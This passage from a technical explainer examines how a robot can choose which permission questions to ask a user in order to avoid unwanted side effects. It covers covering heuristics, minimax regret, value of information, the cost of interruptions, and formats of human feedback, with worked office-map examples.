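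For each feature the robot might ask about, the heuristic computes this estimate for both possible answers and averages the two, weighted by the probability of each answer. The robot asks about the feature with the lowest average.

In the example with chances 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, if the robot asks about feature 1 and it is locked, no more questions are needed. If it is free, the remaining IIS is {2, 3} and the remaining feature sets are {2} and {3}. A safe policy then has a 0.19 chance of existing, so the estimate is 0.19 × 1/0.1 + 0.81 × 2/0.9 = 3.7. Since feature 1 is free nine times in ten, the average estimate for asking about it is 3.33. The same calculation for feature 2 gives about 1.21, so the robot asks about feature 2 first. It then follows the best order, which takes 2.09 questions on average.

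The estimates are rough. After asking about feature 1, the robot needs another 1.71 questions on average, not the estimated 3.33, and after asking about feature 2 it needs 1.09. But the heuristic only has to put the features in the right order, and here it does. It takes more computation, because finding P(safe) requires checking every combination of answers the user might still give.

The office example shows another weakness of the set-cover heuristic, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose the carpet has a 0.7 chance of being free and door 2 has a 0.5 chance. The robot should ask about the carpet first, which takes 1.3 questions on average, compared with 1.5 if it starts with door 2. But the heuristic starts with door 2, because door 2 is in three of the four feature sets and so scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.875, while the carpet scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.775.

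The two box routes inflate the score for door 2, although they do not affect whether a safe policy exists. A simple fix is to drop any feature set that contains all of another set. This leaves {carpet} and {door 2}, with scores of 0.85 for the carpet and 0.75 for door 2, so the robot asks about the carpet first.

### Which guarantees hold

Zhang and colleagues prove that their two counts of covered sets are adaptive submodular. Golovin and Krause (2010) introduced this term in *Adaptive Submodularity* to describe diminishing returns in decisions made one at a time. In one of their examples, a person places sensors around an area and sees after each placement whether the sensor works. The more sensors she has placed, the less extra area she can expect the next one to cover.

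Formally, let ψ be what the robot has learned so far, let ψ′ be what it has learned at some later point, and let *e* be something it has not yet asked about. A count is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from *e* never grows as the robot learns more:

```
Δ(e | ψ)  ≥  Δ(e | ψ′)      whenever ψ ⊆ ψ′
```

Both of the robot's counts satisfy this. Because the features are independent, answers about other features do not change the chance that a given feature is free. Those answers can only reduce the number of uncovered sets containing that feature.

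The property makes a greedy method, one that always takes the largest expected gain for its cost, provably close to the best. Golovin and Krause originally claimed that the greedy method costs at most 1 + ln *Q* times as much as the best possible method, where *Q* is the value that counts as full coverage. After other researchers found a flaw in the proof, Golovin and Krause replaced the bound with (1 + ln *Q*)². *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) recounts this history and disproves the new bound as well. In its counterexample *Q* is 1, so the bound implies that the greedy method is optimal, but the method costs at least 15% more than the best one.

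*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) gives a weaker bound, 4(1 + ln *Q*). A separate proof from 2021 shows that the original bound, 1 + ln *Q*, holds if the outcomes are independent. The robot's features are assumed to be independent, so the original bound still applies here.

Al-Thani and colleagues also require the problem to be "coverable", meaning that full coverage is possible whatever the outcomes turn out to be. The robot's problem isn't coverable. If the user locks both the carpet and door 2, no number of questions will cover the IIS, and if she frees either of them, no number will cover all the feature sets.

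Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the robot doesn't know in advance which collection it can cover, and they invoke the greedy guarantee only for a robot that does know. The guarantee is doubtful even then, because that knowledge would make the features dependent on each other. Suppose the carpet and door 2 each have an even chance of being free, and the robot knows that a safe policy exists. The chance that the carpet is free is then 2/3. If the user locks door 2, that chance rises to 1, so the expected gain from asking about the carpet also rises, which adaptive submodularity does not allow.

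The paper gives no general guarantee for either heuristic. According to the paper, the set-cover heuristic should be close to optimal when every feature is almost certainly free or almost certainly locked, but a proper bound is left to future work.

A closely related method comes from *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013), which studies how to find out whether a logical formula is true with as little testing of its inputs as possible. Whether a safe policy exists can be written as such a formula, with one input for each relevant feature. Applied to the robot, the method multiplies the number of uncovered IISs by the number of uncovered feature sets, and the robot asks the question expected to reduce this product most. The product always reaches zero eventually, because one of the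 two collections is always fully covered in the end. With *k* IISs and *d* feature sets, the expected number of questions is at most (1 + ln(*kd*)) times the minimum.

The guarantee is loose, though. In the three-feature example, *k* and *d* are both 2, so the bound is about 2.4 times the minimum. With chances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the product rule asks about feature 1 first and needs 2.71 questions on average, as many as the set-cover heuristic. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic has no guarantee but needs fewer.

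The bound also weakens as the number of IISs grows. Ten separate routes that each change two features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 IISs, because each IIS contains one of the two features from each route, and the bound rises to about ten times the minimum. Deshpande and colleagues prove that no scoring function of this general type can give a good bound on maps like that. Still, the product rule takes little computation and would be worth testing against the other two.

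### An error in the formula for infeasible sets

Both heuristics depend on having the right IISs. Zhang and colleagues compute them by taking every set of relevant features that has exactly one feature in common with each dominating policy's feature set:

```
S_IIS  =  { Φ ⊆ Φ_rel :  |Φ ∩ Φ′| = 1  for every Φ′ in S_rel }
```

The formula gives the right answer for the office and for the three-feature map, but it is wrong in general. The following counterexample is not from the paper. Suppose three routes change the features {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*}. Locking *a* and *b* blocks all three routes. Freeing *a* opens the {*a*, *c*} route, and freeing *b* opens the {*b*, *c*} route. So {*a*, *b*} fits the paper's definition of an IIS, but the formula rejects it because it shares two features with the first route.

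The formula also rejects every other set. Each feature is on two routes, so a set's overlaps with the three routes add up to an even number. The overlaps therefore can't all be one, because they would add up to three.

An ordinary floor plan can cause the same failure. For example, the quickest route might cross carpets X and Y, while one slower route crosses only X and another crosses only Y. The robot then has no safe policy if both carpets are locked, but it has one if either is free, so {X, Y} is an IIS. The formula misses {X, Y} because the quickest route crosses both carpets.

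The error seems to arise in going from the definition to the formula. A set is an IIS only if each feature in it is the only thing blocking some route, so that freeing the feature opens that route. The formula is stricter than the definition because it requires every route to have exactly one blocking feature.

The right construction is the collection of minimal hitting sets. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every route, and it is minimal if removing any feature stops it from being a hitting set. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023), a paper on constraint satisfaction problems, describes the underlying result as well known: the smallest groups of constraints that conflict are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the smallest groups whose removal ends the conflict. For the robot, removing constraints means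 freeing all the features a route changes. With the three routes above, the minimal hitting sets are {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*}.

The error matters because the robot treats an empty list of IISs as proof that a safe policy exists. In both counterexamples the formula gives an empty list, so the robot would stop before asking anything. The linear program it then runs to find a policy would have no solution, because every route still changes something the user has not permitted. The robot would have no plan, but it would not touch the carpet.

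A designer can avoid even that by running the linear program after every answer to decide whether to stop. Zhang and colleagues did this on their larger maps. A missing IIS then affects only the choice of questions. If they used the printed formula on the smaller maps, some runs may have stopped too early, which would make the heuristics look slightly better than they are.

### How the heuristics performed

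Zhang and colleagues tested the heuristics on simulated floors with simulated user answers. Each map was a 6-by-6 grid with five walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, all placed at random. The robot started in the bottom-left corner and had to turn off a switch in the top-right corner. It did not know which carpets, if any, it was allowed to dirty. For each carpet, the probability that the robot was allowed to dirty it was drawn at random between 0 and 1. The researchers ran 200 trials for each data point.

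Both heuristics asked nearly as few questions as the exact method and fewer than the simpler rules, with the inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic slightly ahead of the other. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds to choose each question, which is a long wait for a user. The heuristics were much faster, and the better one took only slightly longer than the other. However, all the methods averaged between roughly 1.5 and 3 questions, so on maps of this size a clever rule spares the user about one question at most.

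The researchers then kept 14 carpets and varied the range of probabilities that each was free, starting at 0 to 0.5 and moving up. A simpler version of the set-cover heuristic, which only tries to find a safe policy, worked well when most carpets were likely to be free. When most were likely to be locked, a version that only tries to prove that no safe policy exists did well. Another rule, which favours questions that could make one of the endings much more probable, had come close to the set-cover heuristic in the earlier test but did much worse for some of these ranges. The two main heuristics stayed close to the exact method throughout, which is probably the best reason to prefer them, since a designer will rarely know in advance which conditions apply.

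On the larger maps with 40 carpets, the exact method was too slow to run. The researchers instead compared the heuristics with an "oracle" that already knew all the answers and asked only the questions needed to establish the outcome. This is a harder standard, since no real method can be sure of meeting it. In the three-feature example with chances 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the oracle would need 1.5 questions on average, while the best possible robot would need 1.7. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic again came closest to the oracle.

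The simulation apparently drew the answers from the same probabilities that it gave the robot, so the robot's expectations about the user were right on average. A real robot would have to get its probabilities elsewhere, perhaps from earlier users, and those probabilities might be far from correct. On the three-feature map, a robot that uses probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 will ask about feature 2 first. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, it will ask 2.24 questions on average instead of 1.7.

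## Choosing questions that improve a safe policy

When the long detour is available again, the switch robot can reach the switch in 12 steps without anyone's permission. A question can now only save steps, and it saves at most seven, if the user says the carpet is free to change. Here, Zhang and colleagues (2018) let the robot interrupt the user once, before it moves, and ask about at most *k* of the relevant features. The robot must choose those features without any estimate of how likely each answer is.

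### Regret

The robot first needs to know the value of a question once the user has answered it. Let Φ_q be the features the robot asks about and Φ_c the features the user would allow it to change. After the answer, the robot may change only features in both sets, and the question's value is the value of the best policy within those limits. For example, if the robot asks about the carpet and box 1, and the user would allow only box 1 and door 2 to change, the robot may change only box 1 and still has to take the 12-step detour.

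Zhang and colleagues write this value as *u* and build three more quantities on it:

```
u(Φ_q, Φ_c)      =  max V^π   over policies that change no unknown
                              feature outside Φ_q ∩ Φ_c

PMR(Φ_q, Φ_q′)   =  max over Φ_c    of   u(Φ_q′, Φ_c) − u(Φ_q, Φ_c)

MR(Φ_q)          =  max over Φ_q′   of   PMR(Φ_q, Φ_q′)

best question    =  the Φ_q with the smallest MR(Φ_q)
```

The question Φ_q and any alternative Φ_q′ each contain *k* relevant features. The pairwise maximum regret (PMR) is the most the robot could lose by asking Φ_q instead of a particular Φ_q′. The maximum regret (MR) is the largest PMR across all alternatives. The minimax-regret question is the one with the smallest MR.

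The robot can imagine an adversary who hears its question, then picks the user's true wishes and a better question to make the robot's choice look as bad as possible. The adversary gains nothing by having the user allow more than the better question asks about, since extra permissions could only help the robot. The adversary therefore only needs to choose one route that requires at most *k* permissions and have the user grant exactly those. The robot already has the values of these routes from its search for dominating policies (the best policies under each possible set of answers), so it doesn't need to do any more planning.

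### The office with one feature, then two

If the robot may ask about only one feature, the adversary can choose only between the two routes that need a single permission: the 5-step route across the carpet and the 8-step route around the boxes.

Suppose the robot asks about the carpet. If the user would allow only the carpet, the robot loses nothing. If she would allow only door 2, the robot walks 12 steps when a question about the door would have let it walk 8, so the maximum regret is 4. Now suppose it asks about door 2, and the user would allow only the carpet. The robot walks 12 steps instead of 5, for a regret of 7. The robot should ask about the carpet because that question has the lower maximum regret.

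Two features give six possible questions. Each entry below is the number of steps the robot loses if the adversary picks the route at the top of the column.

| Question | Carpet (5) | Past box 1 (6) | Past box 2 (7) | Around boxes (8) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet, door 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | **2** |
| carpet, box 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | **6** |
| carpet, box 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | **6** |
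| box 1, door 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **7** |
| box 2, door 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **7** |
| box 1, box 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | **7** |

The 2 in the first row is the number of extra steps the robot takes if the user would allow changes to box 1 and door 2 but not the carpet. The robot has asked about the carpet and door 2, so it learns only that it may change the door, and it walks around the boxes in 8 steps. It would have needed only 6 if it had asked about box 1 and door 2. It loses no more than 2 steps against any other route, so it should ask about the carpet and door 2.

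The criterion can give the same score to rejected questions that differ in usefulness. Asking about box 1 and door 2 can save six steps, while asking about the two boxes cannot save any, but both questions have a regret of 7 because neither includes the carpet. If two questions tied for first place, a designer would want another way to choose between them.

### How MMRQ-k avoids checking every question

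With ten relevant features and *k* = 4, there are 210 questions to compare. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, MMRQ-k, finds the best one without evaluating them all. It starts with any *k*-feature question and a working set containing only those features. It computes the question's maximum regret and adds the features changed by the adversary's chosen route to the working set. It then repeats these steps with another untried *k*-feature question from the working set. When none remain, it returns the best question it has found.

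In the office with *k* = 2, suppose the algorithm starts with the question about the carpet and door 2. The regret is 2 and the adversary picks the route past box 1, so box 1 joins the working set. That allows two more questions, carpet with box 1 (regret 6) and box 1 with door 2 (regret 7). The adversary's routes for these change nothing outside the working set, so the algorithm stops after three of the six questions, without considering box 2.

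Zhang and colleagues call such a working set a sufficient feature set. To see why stopping is safe, take any question that includes features from outside the set, and swap those for features inside it. By construction, the new question's worst-case adversary route changes only features inside the set, so the features that were swapped out would not have helped against it. The original question therefore does at least as badly against that route, and the robot can ignore the original question without doing worse.

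The other saving, query dominance, uses a similar argument. Suppose the robot has already found that asking about box 1 and door 2 leaves it, in the worst case, 7 steps worse off than the carpet route. It then need not evaluate the question about the two boxes, because that question also leaves out the carpet and so must have a worst-case loss of at least 7 steps. In general, the robot can skip a question if every feature it shares with an earlier question's worst-case route was already covered by that earlier question.

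How much this saves depends on the map. If each route crosses one carpet and the routes have a clear order of preference, the working set for *k* = 2 never grows beyond the best three carpets, however many there are. Zhang and colleagues also describe a map where the set grows to include every relevant carpet and the algorithm has to evaluate every pair.

### Where a greedy choice goes wrong

A quicker method is the Chain of Adversaries, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from work on recommender systems. It starts with an empty question, finds the route the adversary would pick against it, and adds all of that route's features to the question. It repeats these steps while the question has room. In the office, it adds the carpet and then door 2, which is the right answer.

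The slides by Zhang and colleagues show a map with three carpets where it fails. The following four routes reproduce the regrets they report:

| Carpets crossed | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 |
| none | 20 |

With *k* = 2, the adversary first picks the route over carpets 1 and 2, which saves 20 points, and those two carpets fill the question. But if the user locks carpet 1 and would have freed carpet 3, the robot loses 20 points when it could have lost 10. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 has a maximum regret of only 1. The greedy method uses one of the question's two places on carpet 2, which saves only one more point once carpet 1 is free.

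The greedy method can make the same mistake with doors. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the user might let the robot open door 2 as long as it shut the door afterwards. The greedy method asked whether door 2 was locked and whether it could stay open. MMRQ-k asked about door 2 and the carpet, rather than whether the door could stay open, because shutting a door takes only one step.

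### How much careful choice gains

To compare the methods, Zhang and colleagues used the same ten-carpet floors as in their relevant-feature experiments. The robot asked one question before moving, and could move north, east or north-east. They kept the left column and top row clear of carpet, so the robot always had a safe path. The other methods were an exhaustive search, the Chain of Adversaries, a random choice among relevant features, a random choice among all unknown features, and no question at all.

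They scored each question by its normalised regret:

```
(MR(Φ_q) − MR of the best question)  /  (MR of a useless question − MR of the best question)
```

A score of 0 is the best possible, and a score of 1 is no better than asking no questions. In the office with *k* = 2, asking about the carpet and box 1 scores (6 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.8.

MMRQ-k always matched the exhaustive search and took much less time, though more than the greedy method. The greedy method also often found the best question when *k*, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, was small. As *k* grew, it did worse than MMRQ-k, until *k* came close to the total number of carpets and almost any question was good. When all the relevant carpets fitted into one question, every method that chose from them did equally well. When there were slightly too many to fit, even a random choice among them could turn out well. The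 gap between methods was widest at *k* = 4 with all ten carpets relevant.

So the algorithm is worth its computing time when the robot has many relevant features and can ask about only some of them. However, the scores don't measure how many points depended on the choice of question. The robot lost at most 1 point for a bare cell, so on some of these floors the best question may not have saved many more points than the worst.

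### Using probabilities instead

If the robot can estimate how the user will answer, it can choose the question with the highest expected value of information (EVOI). Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, defines this as the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now:

```
EVOI(q)  =  Σ_j P(answer j) × (best value after answer j)   −   (best value now)
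```

The value of a question is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer and keep its old plan. In the office example, this value is the average number of steps saved. If *p* is the chance that a feature is free, asking about the carpet saves 7*p* steps on average and asking about door 2 saves 4*p*.

| Question | Every chance 0.5 | Carpet 0.1, others 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| carpet | 3.5 | 0.7 |
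| door 2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| carpet, door 2 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| box 1, door 2 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

When the user is equally likely to say yes or no about every feature, the two rules give the same result. In the last column, the carpet is cream wool and the user will almost certainly say no. Under minimax regret, the robot still asks about the carpet, because the rule can't account for how likely each answer is. When the robot can ask about only one feature, this loses nearly three steps on average.

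Choosing questions by EVOI also differs from asking about whatever the robot is least sure of. If box 3 has an even chance of being free, the robot is as unsure as it can be about a yes-or-no question, but the answer has no value. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) gives a driving example in which the robot doesn't know whether its user wants to avoid other cars or hit them, or which lane she likes. A method that looks for maximum disagreement shows her the far-left and far-right trajectories, and learns which lane she prefers. Comparing either of those with the middle trajectory is more valuable because it reveals whether she wants a collision. Regret-based questions have a similar advantage. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) reports that they led to faster learning in simulated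 robot tasks than questions chosen to reduce uncertainty, though it didn't include a study of real users.

These methods differ greatly in what the robot must know about the person. Minimax regret needs only the list of features and the values of the routes. EVOI over permissions needs a probability for each relevant feature, or for each combination if the answers are linked. The 2017 method needs more because the robot is unsure of the user's whole reward function. It has to start with a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and a probability for each.

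In return, the 2017 method, which builds its question one option at a time, guarantees at least 75% of the best possible expected value with two options. The guaranteed share falls towards 63% as the number of options grows. (These percentages make sense only if values aren't negative.) But the guarantee is for questions in which the user picks her favourite among complete policies, and it doesn't extend to permissions, where two features may be worthless separately but valuable together.

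Cohn recommends EVOI if the robot has a probability distribution, and a criterion such as maximum regret if it doesn't. That seems right, and the case for EVOI is stronger here than usual. Both rules choose only what to ask, so neither is safer than the other, and the common defense of worst-case rules as the cautious choice doesn't apply. The reason to use minimax regret is that the robot has no trustworthy probabilities, as with a new user in an unfamiliar office. A robot that has worked for fifty similar users probably has some trustworthy probabilities, so it can use EVOI.

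Zhang and colleagues (2018) also measured expected regret, giving each feature the same probability *p* of being free. At very low *p*, the choice of question hardly mattered because the answer was nearly always no. Near 1, the greedy method did about as well as MMRQ-k because its optimistic assumptions were usually correct. In between, MMRQ-k did better, so choosing questions to limit worst-case regret can also work reasonably well on average.

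### Whether to interrupt at all

The limit of *k* features represents the user's patience, but the robot can't use minimax regret to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. It has to weigh the gain from asking against a cost. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts a fixed cost *c* from the value of each question, and the agent asks the one with the highest net value. When no question has a positive net value, the agent stops asking and acts.

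Suppose answering a question in the office bothers the user as much as 1.5 extra robot steps, and she has a 0.5 chance of saying yes to each question. Asking about the carpet saves 3.5 steps on average, so the robot asks. If she says no, asking about door 2 saves 2 steps on average, so the robot asks again. If she says yes to that, asking about box 1 saves only 1 step on average, so the robot stops asking and walks around the boxes. Cohn found the same pattern in a small simulated grid, where each further question usually helped less than the one before, until the next one was no longer worth asking.

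A robot that considers only one question at a time can stop asking too soon. If the route around the boxes were removed and the carpet locked, permission for door 2 alone or box 1 alone would not shorten the trip, but both together would cut it from 12 steps to 6. A robot judging each question separately would ask neither, even though asking both would save 1.5 steps on average if each permission has an even chance of being granted. In Cohn's tests, however, two questions chosen one after the other did about as well as the best fixed pair picked in hindsight.

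The robot may also overestimate the value of a question if it will learn something useful anyway. In another of Cohn's simulations, the agent expected a gain of about 0.021 from its question. The real gain fell to 0.016 when one random piece of information arrived afterwards, and to 0.012 when two did.

Even without probabilities, the robot can bound how much more it could gain by asking. Once the user has locked the carpet and freed door 2, the robot has an 8-step route, and no answer about the boxes can shorten it to fewer than 6. If asking a question is worse than taking two extra steps, the robot should stop asking, whatever the probabilities. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a similar rule, which ends the questions once the worst-case loss is acceptable or asking has become too burdensome. This loss is how much worse the robot's decision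 is than the best one under the user's true wishes. Requiring it to be tiny can take extra questions. In Regan and Boutilier's tests in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the system found a nearly optimal policy in under 50 questions but needed more to prove that it was nearly optimal.

Cohn suggests that the robot postpone a question if its next action would be the same whatever the answer. For example, with the carpet locked and door 2 free, every good route goes through door 1, so the robot can go that far before it asks about box 1. In a nine-square grid where the agent was unsure what its actions would do, waiting raised the average gain from 0.715 to 0.869, because by the time it asked, the agent knew which part of the grid it was in. When the agent was unsure about rewards, waiting made no difference.

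A robot deciding whether to wait before asking must weigh the gain against the effect of a late interruption on the person. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. A fixed penalty per question doesn't account for these effects or for the other demands on the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person helping with several tasks, where an agent that looks for missing information itself leaves her free to help with the other tasks.

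Asking is also less valuable if the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested an assistant that weighs each question's expected benefit. In household planning tasks, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask, with a fifth as many questions. It also took into account that asking was not always efficient when mistakes were easy to correct. A door that the user can push shut is easier to put right than a muddy carpet, so acting first may be reasonable there, though under the conservative assumption she would have to permit that in advance.

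## Choosing the form of the question and judging the answers

So far the robot has asked only whether it may change a feature, and the user has always answered correctly. It could instead ask her to rate a change, correct its movements or show it a better route. These formats differ in how much the robot learns, how much work the user does, and whether she can answer before the robot dirties the carpet.

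### What the robot can ask for

| Format | What the robot learns | What it costs the user | Before the robot acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for a feature | whether she allows one kind of change throughout the task | one short answer, if she can picture the change | yes |
| Approval of an action | whether she accepts one action in one situation | many small answers | yes, if the robot can describe the situation |
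| Severity rating | how much she minds | a harder judgement than yes or no | yes |
| Correction | which action was wrong and what to do instead | constant watching | no, except in a simulator |
| Ranking | which of two actions she minds less | one quick choice | yes |
| Demonstration | one acceptable way to do the task | doing the task herself | yes |
| Gaze | where she looks | little effort, but it needs an eye tracker | only if she has something to watch |
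| Judgement of imagined behaviour | which parts of a pictured run she accepts | watching and labelling clips | yes |

Permission to change a feature covers the most cases per answer. If the user says the carpet may get dirty, her answer applies to every route that crosses it. Approval of a single step onto the carpet applies only to that step, unless the robot guesses that other steps are similar. But permission for a feature is less precise, because the user can't use it to allow dirt on the edge of the carpet and forbid it in the middle.

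Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, compared several formats in simulated box-pushing and driving tasks. In the approval format, the robot picked situations and actions at random and asked a person to approve or reject each action in its situation. The robot could not tell mild harm from severe harm when a strict reviewer rejected every harmful action, and it never learned about mild harm when a lenient reviewer rejected only severe harm. They add that people may find it hard to judge actions in isolation, because a single action doesn't show what the robot is doing overall.

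Severity ratings help most when every route does some harm. If the long detour were unavailable and a user locked both the carpet and door 2, the switch robot would have no safe policy. If she also said she minded the carpet a lot and the door only slightly, the robot could at least request an exception for the door.

Corrections needed the fewest responses in both simulated tasks. The robot carries out its plan while a person watches, stops it when it goes wrong, and names a better action. The robot then assumes that every other action in that situation is unacceptable, so one correction produces several labels. But the person has to watch the whole time, and stopping the robot once it is on the carpet is too late to prevent the side effect.

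The user gives demonstrations before the robot moves, but the robot can easily misread them. In this version, it compares the user's actions with its own plan and treats every difference as a sign of harm. If the user walks around the boxes out of habit, the robot concludes that moving box 1 is harmful, although she may not care. In the simulations, more demonstrations did not always reduce the harm. The robot saw too few examples of harmful actions and learned nothing about situations the user never entered.

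Rankings have a similar problem. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot shows two actions and asks which is safer. It marks the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable, even when both are harmless or both are harmful. If both boxes hold glass and the user says she would rather the robot moved box 1, a robot following this rule would treat her answer as permission to move it. A ranking can show which of two side effects she minds less, but the robot still has to ask whether she accepts either.

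With gaze, the robot marks an action as acceptable if its outcome lies in the direction where the person is looking on average. This takes almost no effort from the person. The method seems reasonable for a video game, where players probably look where they want to go, but someone in an office might stare at a vase because she is afraid for it.

### Which questions people find easy

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) studies three kinds of question a robot can ask while learning a skill. In a label question, the robot performs the skill and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration question, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show what to do. In a feature question, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether an object's colour matters.

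In a first study of how people ask questions, twelve participants watched videos of four abstract tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to stand for a sandwich, and then questioned the experimenter. They asked an average of about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were about features, 14% were requests to judge an action and 4% were requests for a demonstration.

About a quarter of the feature questions were about whether a feature could take a certain value, the same form as the switch robot's permission questions, such as "May the carpet get dirty?" Slightly more were about whether a feature had to have a certain value, as in "Does the carpet have to stay clean?" People also kept their questions simple to answer, and 81% of them called for a yes or a no.

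People pointed at something, handled it or acted out what they meant in 62% of their questions. The robot should do the same where it can. The user doesn't know which box is labelled box 1 in the robot's model, so the robot should point to it. It could show her a picture of a dirty carpet, since acting that out would mean dirtying the carpet.

In a second experiment, people taught skills to a humanoid robot that asked all three kinds of question. They found label questions the easiest to answer and, according to a Georgia Tech news release, 72% of them rated feature questions the smartest.

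This is slightly awkward for a robot meant to avoid side effects, because the easiest question is one it asks after acting. Label questions are also less informative when the answer is no. If the robot showed the user the route past box 1 and she rejected it, her answer would not show whether she objected to moving the box or opening the door. Some of the human learners avoided this problem by asking about one step at a time.

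Both experiments were about learning skills, and the participants' own property was not at risk. The question a person finds easiest may not be the one she answers most accurately. But her opinion of the questions still matters. In earlier work, Cakmak and Thomaz found that teachers sometimes ignored a robot's questions, particularly those they thought were bad. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010) also found that people considered a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions.

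### Judging behaviour that has not happened

A robot can keep the ease of a label question and avoid the damage by showing the person imagined behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2020) proposed a way to do this, called ReQueST. The system first learns a model of its environment from recorded behaviour, then uses the model to generate behaviour that has never happened. A person labels this behaviour with rewards, and the system learns to predict her labels before it acts.

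The system generates four kinds of behaviour for the user to label: behaviour it expects her to like, behaviour it expects her to dislike, behaviour it is unsure about, and behaviour unlike anything it has shown her before. Showing her behaviour it expects her to like is useful because it exposes the system's mistakes. In the office, the robot rates the 5-step walk across the carpet highest, and the user could object as soon as she sees the muddy carpet.

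Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users in a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz and colleagues tested it with human contractors, who supplied safe recordings of a three-dimensional object-collecting task and later gave the feedback. The trained agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

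This is better evidence than most formats have, because real people gave the answers. But the approach requires a lot of recorded behaviour and a model that can produce convincing pictures. If no recording shows a dirty carpet, the model may be unable to depict one, and the user will approve a clip in which the carpet stays clean.

### Letting the robot choose the format

Since each format has its own weakness, Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot switch between them. Their method, adaptive feedback selection, learns a penalty for side effects instead of a list of permissions. The robot begins by assuming that none of its actions does any harm, which is the opposite of the conservative assumption. It then asks questions in rounds until its budget runs out:

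1. **Cluster the states.** The robot groups situations that have similar features. In a room with vases, the groups might be squares with no vase, squares with a vase on hard floor and squares with a vase on carpet.
2. **Find where its predictions were wrong.** For each group, it compares the user's latest answers with what it had predicted before it received them.
3. **Pick the critical states.** It asks about more situations from the groups where its predictions were furthest off.
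4. **Choose a format.** It weighs how well each format has worked against its cost and the chance that the user will answer.
5. **Learn from the answers.** It labels each action as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, and trains a classifier to extend these labels to situations it has not asked about.

After the questions, the robot turns the labels into penalties of 0, 5 or 10 and plans its task again. Any action the user disapproves of counts as severe unless the question format lets her say otherwise.

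Steps 2 and 4 use Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D below, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more. *p* is what the user's answers have shown so far, and *q* is what the robot predicts.

```
error in group k       IG(k)  =  average of D(p now ‖ q before)
                                 over the states last sampled from k

mismatch left by f     V(f)   =  average of D(p now ‖ q now)
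                                 over the critical states

format to use          the f with the largest

                       ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f))   +   √( log t / (n_f + ε) )
```

In the last formula, ψ(*f*) is the chance that the user will answer in format *f*, *C*(*f*) is the burden on her of doing so, *t* is the round number, and *n*_f is how many times the robot has received that format. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The square root gives more weight to formats the robot has rarely received, so that it doesn't settle too early on the one that worked first.

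The robot divides its questions among the groups in proportion to the errors found in step 2. Suppose it can ask ten questions, and the three groups account for 55%, 35% and 10% of the total error. Rounding down gives them five, three and one, and the leftover question goes to the group with the largest error. Every group gets at least one question, because otherwise the robot could not tell whether its predictions there had become wrong.

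The placing of *V*(*f*) in the formula looks like a mistake at first. The paper calls it the "information gain" of a format, and the robot is meant to maximise information gain, yet the formula divides by it. An earlier workshop version, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, clears this up. The quantity is the mismatch that remains after the robot has trained on the answers, so a lower value means that the format helped more. Some invented numbers show the difference:

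| | Approval | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer, ψ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cost, *C* | 1 | 3 |
| Remaining mismatch, *V* | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| ψ / (*V* × *C*), as in the paper | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| ψ × *V* / *C*, if *V* were a gain | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The paper's rule scores corrections higher than approval because they leave the robot with far less to learn, even though they take a lot of effort and the user often declines to give them. If *V* were in the numerator, the robot would choose approval because approval had worked worse.

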